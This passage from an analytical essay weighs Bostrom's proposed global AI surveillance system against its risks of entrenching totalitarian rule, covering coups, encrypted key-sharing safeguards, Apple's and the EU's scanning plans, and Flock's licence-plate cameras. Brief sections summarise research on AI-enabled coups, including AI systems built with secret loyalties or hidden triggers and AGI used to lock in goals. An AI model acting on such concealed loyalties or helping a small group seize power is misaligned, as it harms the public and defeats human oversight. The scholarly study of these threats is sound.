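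He may underrate courts and elections, which also restrain governments. But governments' incompetence did protect people, and AI is weakening that protection. If software can review video as fast as British ministers claim, police can use recordings that nobody previously had time to watch.

Surveillance could help an elected government entrench itself without abolishing elections. The government could learn an opposition party's plans, find embarrassing facts about candidates or scare off donors. Rivals without the same access couldn't do the same. But a president who lost anyway and refused to leave would still need people to keep him in office.

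### Police, soldiers and successors

Narrow surveillance tools can identify an opponent, but people still have to arrest, charge and imprison her. If enough of them refuse, the ruler cannot act on the names the tools produce.

Insiders have been a greater danger to dictators than popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to insider coups, and about one in ten to popular uprisings. Surveillance that prevented every uprising would have directly saved only about one in ten of these leaders. It would have saved some others indirectly, because mass protest sometimes prompts insiders to stage a coup.

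A ruler could also monitor insiders, but a coup may need only a few people, who are harder to detect than a movement. If each person has a one in ten chance of being noticed, as assumed above, five officers would all escape notice 59 per cent of the time. Some of the plotters might also run the surveillance system, and a ruler who puts one trusted person in charge of it creates a powerful rival.

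Surveillance might do more to prevent mutiny among ordinary soldiers. A soldier who doesn't want to fire on a crowd is safer if the rest of his unit also refuses, so mutineers face the same problem as protesters. If officers hear everything soldiers say in the barracks, few will dare to ask what the others think. Even so, the ruler can't be sure his soldiers will shoot when he orders them to.

A coup may also replace the ruler but leave the regime in place. New leaders who inherit a working surveillance system have good reasons to keep it, especially if they took power by force and expect others to try the same.

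In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats succession as one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian rule. The Soviet Union became less oppressive after Stalin died, and so did China after Mao, because the new leaders did not want to continue in the same way. Caplan also thinks that freer and richer countries undermine totalitarian ones by showing that people can live differently. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if there were only one country.

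These are guesses, as Caplan says, but the difference between the last two matters for Bostrom's proposal. An authority strong enough to impose monitoring on every country could leave dissidents with nowhere to flee and no freer country to point to. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow experiments that could reveal a better system.

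Regimes can also solve the succession problem without advanced technology. North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice. So narrow surveillance isn't necessary for a dictatorship to last several generations, though it would probably help.

Lasting for ever is much harder. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 34 years. If surveillance halves the yearly risk, this rises to about 69 years, roughly a lifetime. To have an even chance of surviving for 1,000 years, the regime would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent. Surveillance alone seems unlikely to achieve that, since it would have to remove nearly all the danger from coups, quarrels over succession, wars and economic collapse.

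More capable AI could remove some of these limits. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace those others. A leader might command AI systems loyal only to him, including military robots that don't refuse orders. The paper also warns that a developer could build secret loyalties into systems used by others, and that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful AI. These dangers depend on AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, which a collection of narrow detectors cannot do.

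*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do. It argues that such AI could store a detailed set of goals without error and pursue them for millions of years, if the institution it served could resist outside threats. This would solve the succession problem, since the system carrying out the founders' wishes would never die or change its goals. A face-matching program has no goals to preserve, and it works just as well for rebels who capture it.

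A regime that uses narrow AI to survive for 40 more years may still be in power when someone builds the more capable kind. By then, its citizens may have no organisations left that could object.

### A system waiting to be switched on

Bostrom acknowledges that building a surveillance system in advance creates the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and that this is a risk even if the system is kept largely unused and nobody intends to use it fully.

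The writer Julian Sanchez imagines a law that puts cameras in every home but lets the authorities switch them on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law scrupulously for many years. But Sanchez argues that the system would be "difficult to dismantle", and too powerful if it fell into the hands of people willing to use it against the public, whether out of malice, panic or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

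The speed of the change makes this especially dangerous. The Stasi took decades to build its network, so East Germans who wanted to leave had some warning, and about 2.7 million of them left before the Wall went up in 1961. A government that inherited a finished Panopticon could start watching every opponent on its first day, before they had time to organise, hide or leave.

Bostrom replies that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one begun in a crisis. Governments turn to surveillance when they are frightened, as Chinese police did in the months after unrest. If some country will build such a system anyway, it might be better for careful people to design it while there is time to argue about the rules.

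Whether building the system early is safer than waiting depends on how likely a crisis is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance within a century of a crisis that would make a country build the system in a hurry, and a 50 per cent chance that the country would then use it for totalitarian rule. Waiting then carries a 10 per cent risk of totalitarian rule. Building early avoids the hurried version, but a country could also abuse the careful one in a crisis. If a crisis would bring a 30 per cent chance of such abuse, that adds 6 percentage points of risk. Building early is then safer only if the chance of abuse in a century without a crisis is below 5 per cent.

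If a government willing to abuse the system had a 1 per cent chance of coming to power each year, the chance of at least one such government in a century would be 63 per cent. The safeguards would have to hold against such a government more than nine times out of ten, which is a demanding requirement. The answer would be different for a country that is likely to face a crisis but unlikely to elect such a government, so the reply could be right for only some countries.

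The case for building surveillance early also assumes that the early system would take the place of one built in a crisis. East Germany founded the Stasi in 1950 and expanded it enormously after the uprising of June 1953. The Stasi was hardly a well-intentioned project, which limits the comparison, but it is a reminder that frightened governments can enlarge the systems they already have, and that having one makes expansion easier.

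Bostrom also replies that the protection might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism. This reply doesn't depend on pre-emption, and it could be right if a black ball is likely enough and the system would stop it. But fairly crude tools can help a regime against its opponents, whereas nobody has demonstrated the reliability needed to protect against a lone attacker. A state could therefore end up with the political danger and little of the protection.

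### Whether repression creates attackers

Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. He claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilization. He means both followers of totalitarian ideologies, some of whom come to glorify death, and victims who lose all sympathy for humanity. If monitoring and policing slowly became totalitarian, they would create more such people, which would seem to justify still more monitoring.

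He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities later send her to a labour brigade. The military then recruits her to a secret radio base because she is a brilliant astrophysicist. There she receives a message from another planet warning humans to stay silent. She has come to despise humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

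A novel cannot show how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no data. Even his example is mixed, since Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not a totalitarian state. Real cases are mixed too. Aum Shinrikyo formed in democratic Japan, while Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, had been tortured in an Egyptian prison.

At the rate of one attacker per million people assumed earlier, repression that radicalised just one more person in every million would double the number of attackers, and so the number the system is expected to miss. If a single successful attack were fatal and the system missed one attacker in 10,000, the chance of stopping them all would fall from 44 to 19 per cent. For a system that met the strict standard, the risk of failure would rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

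Surveillance could still help even if repression created more attackers. If the system missed only 1 per cent of attackers, repression would have to multiply their number by 100 before as many succeeded as with no surveillance. The argument against surveillance is stronger before a black ball exists, when the system has nothing to stop but may already be turning people against the regime.

The argument is also stronger if the new enemies work for the state. Ye could answer the message because the government that had ruined her life gave her access to its radio transmitter. A Panopticon would need tens of thousands of officers and engineers to maintain its software. Some would have relatives whom the system had harmed, and they would know best how to avoid being seen.

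## Safeguards meant to confine the system to mass-destruction plots

A detector that reports only one kind of act reveals very little else about the people it monitors, which might itself protect citizens from political abuse. Officers would learn that someone is assembling a bomb, but not whom he had dinner with or what he said about the president.

Such a detector reveals very little information, which can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a detector flags a person with probability p on a given day, its daily report contains on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At the rate assumed earlier, one flag per 10,000 days, this is about 0.0015 bits a day, or half a bit a year, whereas a day of video at a million bits per second contains 86 billion bits.

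A small output limits what a nosy officer can learn by accident, but not what a government can learn by changing what the detector looks for. A detector that flagged supporters of a banned party as often as another flagged mass-destruction plots would reveal just as little, and the secret police would need nothing more.

It is usually easy to change what a surveillance system looks for. The operator of a face-matching system can add a photograph to the watchlist, and the operator of a language model can rewrite its instructions. A classifier trained to recognise bomb-making would need new examples to detect dissent, but these would be much easier to find than examples of mass-destruction plots, since an authoritarian police force may have thousands of recordings of its opponents.

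Narrow inputs are a better safeguard than narrow targets. Software that screens DNA orders receives only DNA sequences, so no change to its target list could make it find critics of the government. The classifier behind a freedom tag would receive nearly everything its wearer said and did, so its safety would depend on who could change its target and who could see the footage.

### Structured transparency in one alarm

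*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to control both. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot, for example, lets officials count votes without learning how anyone voted. A sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no explosives without revealing what else is in it.

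Such arrangements are hard to extend to other information. Anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. One fact often comes bundled with others, as when police have to watch footage of a whole street to check whether one suspect was there. An overseer who checks for misuse needs access to the same data, and so needs oversight too.

Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard for the Panopticon. Several independent parties would have to give permission for the system to operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information she legitimately needed. He doesn't work out a design, but the tools that Trask and colleagues describe suggest how one alarm might be handled:

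1. The tag encrypts its video and adds a digital signature, which shows that the footage is genuine.
2. A detector analyses the video without decrypting it.
3. The detector reports only whether the footage matches an approved description of an attack.
4. If it does, five bodies consider the case: the police, a court, a parliamentary committee, a privacy commissioner and a foreign inspectorate. Each holds part of the decryption key, and any three can unlock the footage together.
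5. They unlock ten minutes of video with the faces blurred. If a reviewer thinks the alarm is real, three of the bodies must vote again to release the wearer's name.
6. The system records every step in a log that all five bodies keep, along with a mathematical proof that the approved detector produced the match.

There are two established ways to analyse encrypted video. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with scrambled data and gets a scrambled answer that only the keyholder can read. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations each receive a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate the answer together without seeing the original.

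The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. The key is a number K in the equation of a curve, y = K + ax + bx², where a and b are random numbers. Each body receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and so reveal K, its height at x = 0. Two points are consistent with every possible value of K, so two bodies that conspired would learn nothing about K. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, which makes it exactly true that two points reveal nothing.

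These tools would do much to solve the problem of overseeing the overseers, because an auditor could check that the overseers followed the rules without seeing the footage. The tools could also reassure governments worried about foreign inspectors watching their soldiers, since an inspectorate could hold part of a key without having access to the video.

The main obstacle is cost. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks and that multi-party computation needs a lot of communication between the parties. Interpreting continuous video from eight billion people is a much harder task, and Bostrom's illustrative budget is only 1.6 cents per person per hour. A cheaper system would probably decrypt the footage inside sealed chips, and people would then have to trust whoever made the chips.

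Encryption also can't stop the three bodies from copying a clip once they have unlocked it. Trask and colleagues accept that the copying problem can never truly be solved, and they describe their tools as "morally agnostic". A dictatorship could use a perfectly encrypted system to enforce its rules as effectively as a democracy could.

### What shared control costs

Suppose each of the five bodies has a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of a government that wants to abuse the system. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least three fall is 0.86 per cent, about one-twelfth of the risk of trusting one body. But if the same government appoints the heads of all five, it can capture them together, and sharing control is hardly safer than trusting one body.

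The approval requirement also makes the system less reliable. If each body answers an urgent request within five minutes nine times in ten, 0.86 per cent of requests will not get three approvals in time. About 70 of the 8,200 attackers assumed earlier would then gain extra minutes, which could be decisive when an alarm leaves only half an hour to act. The strict standard leaves almost no room for such delays. Duty officers could answer faster, but an officer who approves requests within seconds all day is probably not examining them.

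In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Eric Drexler, an engineer who suggested the name "structured transparency", proposes further controls. The system would keep evidence anonymous until someone with the right permission asked for an identity. Filters would block questions outside the system's purpose, and a "query budget" would limit the number of searches. He argues that this limit can prevent mass surveillance.

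A budget limiting how many people officials can identify would stop them from browsing through everyone's lives, but preventing attacks requires a large one. At the rate assumed earlier, police would make about 8,200 visits a day worldwide, or 100 a day in a country of 100 million. A budget that allowed these visits would let that country's government identify 36,500 people a year, more than enough to find the organisers of most opposition groups. The filters would therefore matter more than the budget, and they protect people only if the government can't rewrite them.

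### Citizen panels, suspect lists and monitors that forget

Bostrom's citizen panels would send a clip to the authorities on ten votes out of 100. The low threshold helps catch plots, but it gives little protection to unpopular minorities. If one citizen in five would vote to investigate a meeting of some despised party, a clip of it has a 99.8 per cent chance of reaching the authorities. If only one in 20 would, the chance is about 3 per cent.

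Requiring 50 votes would protect the party, but if each viewer recognised a real plot only half the time, nearly half of the real plots would never reach the authorities. The panels would also teach viewers about weapons. If the system caught all 8,200 attackers in a year, 820,000 viewers would have seen someone preparing a working weapon.

The panels would be most useful for exposing a secret change in what the system targets. If the clips began to show political meetings instead of workbenches, millions of people would notice. But a government could avoid detection by sending political alarms straight to the police, so the panels would work as a safeguard only if nobody could use the footage without going through them.

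If only listed suspects wore tags, as in Bostrom's partial version, most people would not be constantly monitored. Because the tags would be visible, journalists could count the wearers and ask why, for example, a trade unionist was among them. The power to abuse the system would shift to whoever wrote the list. Such lists tend to grow, because an official who leaves out a future attacker faces more blame than one who adds a harmless person. CBS News reported in 2023 that the US government's terrorist watchlist had nearly doubled in six years to about two million people.

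Another option is an AI monitor whose memory the operators erase after each use. *Defense favoured coordination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that sufficiently secure AI could act as a trusted intermediary for information that people would not otherwise share. A surveillance monitor of this kind would watch a person's day, report either a match or nothing, and then lose all record of what it had seen. Human reviewers cannot erase their memories, so a Stasi informer could repeat a secret years later, and an officer can use one for blackmail.

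Resetting the monitor would also make it easier to test. Inspectors could show fresh copies of the same software thousands of staged scenes, including strikes and political meetings, and each copy would respond with no record of the other tests. The inspectors might still miss a hidden instruction triggered only by a particular name or phrase.

Erasing the monitor's memory doesn't erase the footage, so someone would still have to show that no other copy existed. They would also have to show that the monitor in use was the one the inspectors had tested. Even if the monitor could output only one word per person, someone who changed its instructions could use it to compile a list of dissidents.

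### Scanning on personal devices

The detector could run on each person's own device instead of on encrypted data in the cloud, so that footage left the device only after a match. Apple planned a similar system in August 2021, in which iPhones would have compared photographs bound for iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Apple could have opened the matching images only after about 30 matches on one account, and each fingerprint had to come from at least two child-protection organisations under different governments.

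Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, criticised on-device scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) because it searches everyone, whereas investigators normally need a reason to search a particular person. They also noted that matching software works the same way whatever it is looking for, so a government could add political images to the list. Users couldn't easily detect this, because a fingerprint doesn't show what image it came from.

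The researchers also warned that putting a detector on every phone lets attackers study it. They can alter forbidden material until it no longer matches, or create harmless images that match and use them to frame someone. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers extracted the company's fingerprinting software and found different images with the same fingerprint. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

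Letting attackers practise against the detector would be especially dangerous in a system meant to stop mass destruction. An attacker who could run the detector at home could rearrange his workbench until it raised no alarm, and he could fail repeatedly without consequence. Keeping the detector in the cloud would prevent this, but the footage would then have to leave the device. A state that could afford to analyse encrypted data could protect both the footage and the detector.

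In May 2022 the European Commission made a similar proposal, which would have let authorities order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, so in practice services would have had to scan them on people's devices. Critics called the plan "chat control". The European Parliament's position, adopted in November 2023, excluded encrypted messages and limited scanning to suspects under court orders. In November 2025 EU governments dropped compulsory scanning but wanted to make voluntary scanning permanently legal. A temporary law allowing voluntary scanning was due to expire in April 2026, and Parliament and the governments were still negotiating at the start of that year.

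Almost everyone condemns child sexual abuse, so this is close to the best case for a purpose limit. Even so, the Commission's original proposal included recognising new images and detecting adults who approach children for sex, both of which require much more interpretation than matching known images. Balkan Insight reported in 2023 that Europol, the EU's police agency, had suggested in a meeting with the Commission that detection could also be useful against other crimes.

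### Flock and the drift of purposes

The American company Flock Safety, founded in 2017, sells automated licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and record the time and place. Police forces that agree to share can search one another's cameras. According to an advocacy group cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety’s License Plate Camera*, the cameras are in more than 5,000 American cities and towns.

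Police departments usually justify the cameras by pointing to stolen cars, violent crime and missing people, but officers have also used them for other purposes. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion, and that local police were running searches on behalf of immigration authorities. Later that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined 12 million searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with protests.

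This is function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The cameras already recorded every car, so nobody had to retrain any software. Officers only had to enter a different reason for searching.

Flock replied that the Texas police had been looking for the woman because her family feared for her safety. It says its customers own their data and decide whether to share it, and that it deletes records after 30 days by default and logs every search. In 2025 it paused pilot programmes with federal agencies and added filters to block searches for immigration or abortion cases in states that prohibit such searches.

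The logs are a safeguard, since journalists and campaigners used them to discover the questionable searches. But they expose misuse only after it happens, and only if someone outside the police can read them. The filters depend on the reason an officer types in, so an officer who writes "investigation" can get past them.

Newer features could widen the system's uses further by letting cameras bought to read number plates identify people by their opinions. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank-Harmon and Cavedon, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago while federal agents have orders to look out for "anti-government agitators". A camera trained to read text alerts the agents to her pro-immigration bumper sticker.

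Public opposition has had some effect. De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026), who both work for digital rights advocacy groups, report in *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* that more than 130 cities in 20 states have ended their contracts with Flock. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on Flock in September 2026. Law Street Media counted 23 federal lawsuits against the company, excluding those that named only cities.

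If the advocacy group's figure is right, the cancellations amount to less than 3 per cent of the places that have the cameras. Residents of a city that cancels also still drive past cameras in neighbouring cities. But the cancellations show that people can remove surveillance when they can see the cameras and elect the council that pays for them. Under a national Panopticon, they would have only one government to persuade, the one operating the system.

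### The European ban on predicting criminals

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data, such as age, debts or place of residence, to evaluate someone.

The ban has an exception for software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban applies only to predictions about people, so forecasts of where burglaries will happen, such as Geolitica's, generally fall outside it. Because the ban covers predictions based "solely" on profiling, a police force could also avoid it by combining a profile with other evidence.

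The ban would do little to restrict a Panopticon, because a classifier that reacted to someone assembling a bomb would be responding to what the person did rather than to a profile. The Act also doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably describe a system against weapons of mass destruction that way. The Act does restrict live facial recognition by police in public places, but allows it, with authorisation, to prevent a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack.

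For the uses it does cover, the Act binds a government more firmly than a national law would. No member state can repeal it alone, and the Commission can sue a state that ignores it in the EU's Court of Justice. Enforcement is weaker against police than against companies. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but each state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

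### Companies that refuse

AI companies can also restrict what governments do with their products. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War*, the department cancelled Anthropic's contract and signed one with OpenAI instead. The government also moved to exclude Anthropic from other federal work. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked those measures.

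A court can stop a government from punishing a company for refusing, but it can't make the government buy from it. OpenAI said its own agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. If so, the government accepted some limit in its new contract. But a limit to "lawful" use is weak on its own, because American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers.

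A company's refusal, like a chokepoint for weapons materials, works when there are few suppliers and no good substitute. In 2026 only a handful of companies make the most capable general-purpose models, so an agreement among them to refuse might delay a government considerably. But many firms sell face recognition and licence-plate readers, and a state can run downloadable language models on its own computers without anyone's permission. Vendors' limits are therefore weakest for the narrow tools that are already enough to help a regime suppress its opponents.

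### Which safeguards bind a hostile government

A government that wants to remove a safeguard can usually do so eventually, so the important questions are how long it takes and whether the public can see it happening. The times below are rough guesses for a country that already has a working Panopticon.

| Safeguard | What the government would have to do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions that define the detector's target | Rewrite them | Minutes |
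| Audit log | Stop outsiders from reading it | Days |
| Vendor's terms of use | Find another supplier | Weeks or months |
| National law or approval body | Change the law or replace the members | Months |
| Shared keys, some held abroad | Replace every tag or build a second system | Months or years |
| Data that nobody collects | Install sensors | Months or years |

Shared keys offer the best protection once the system exists, provided that the tags themselves enforce them. Engineers could build tags that accept new software only if three of the five bodies have signed it. If a new government then ordered a different target list, the tags would reject it without those signatures. The government could get domestic signatures by threatening or replacing the keyholders, so at least three of the five would have to be abroad.

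Foreign keyholders might withhold approval during a real attack to extract a concession, and a population might reasonably object to letting other countries decide when its police can act. A government could also bypass the keyholders by using ordinary cameras and phones. Bostrom warns that even a system that works as intended might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards. He also warns that a project may be subverted during construction, or have design flaws that appear only after a period of normal operation.

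Delay is still useful, because opponents who see the government replacing millions of tags have some warning. If the government only has to edit a list, they may not find out until the arrests begin.

Deleting footage quickly would prevent later governments from searching it. But after a new weapon became known, the authorities might want old footage to find people who had already started building one. Keeping footage longer would help them search for attackers and also give a hostile future government more of everyone's conversations.

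Information is hardest for a government to abuse when nobody has collected it. Universal monitoring removes that protection as soon as it begins. DNA screening mostly preserves it, because a government that took over every screening company would learn which laboratories had ordered which genes but would still need other information to identify its critics.
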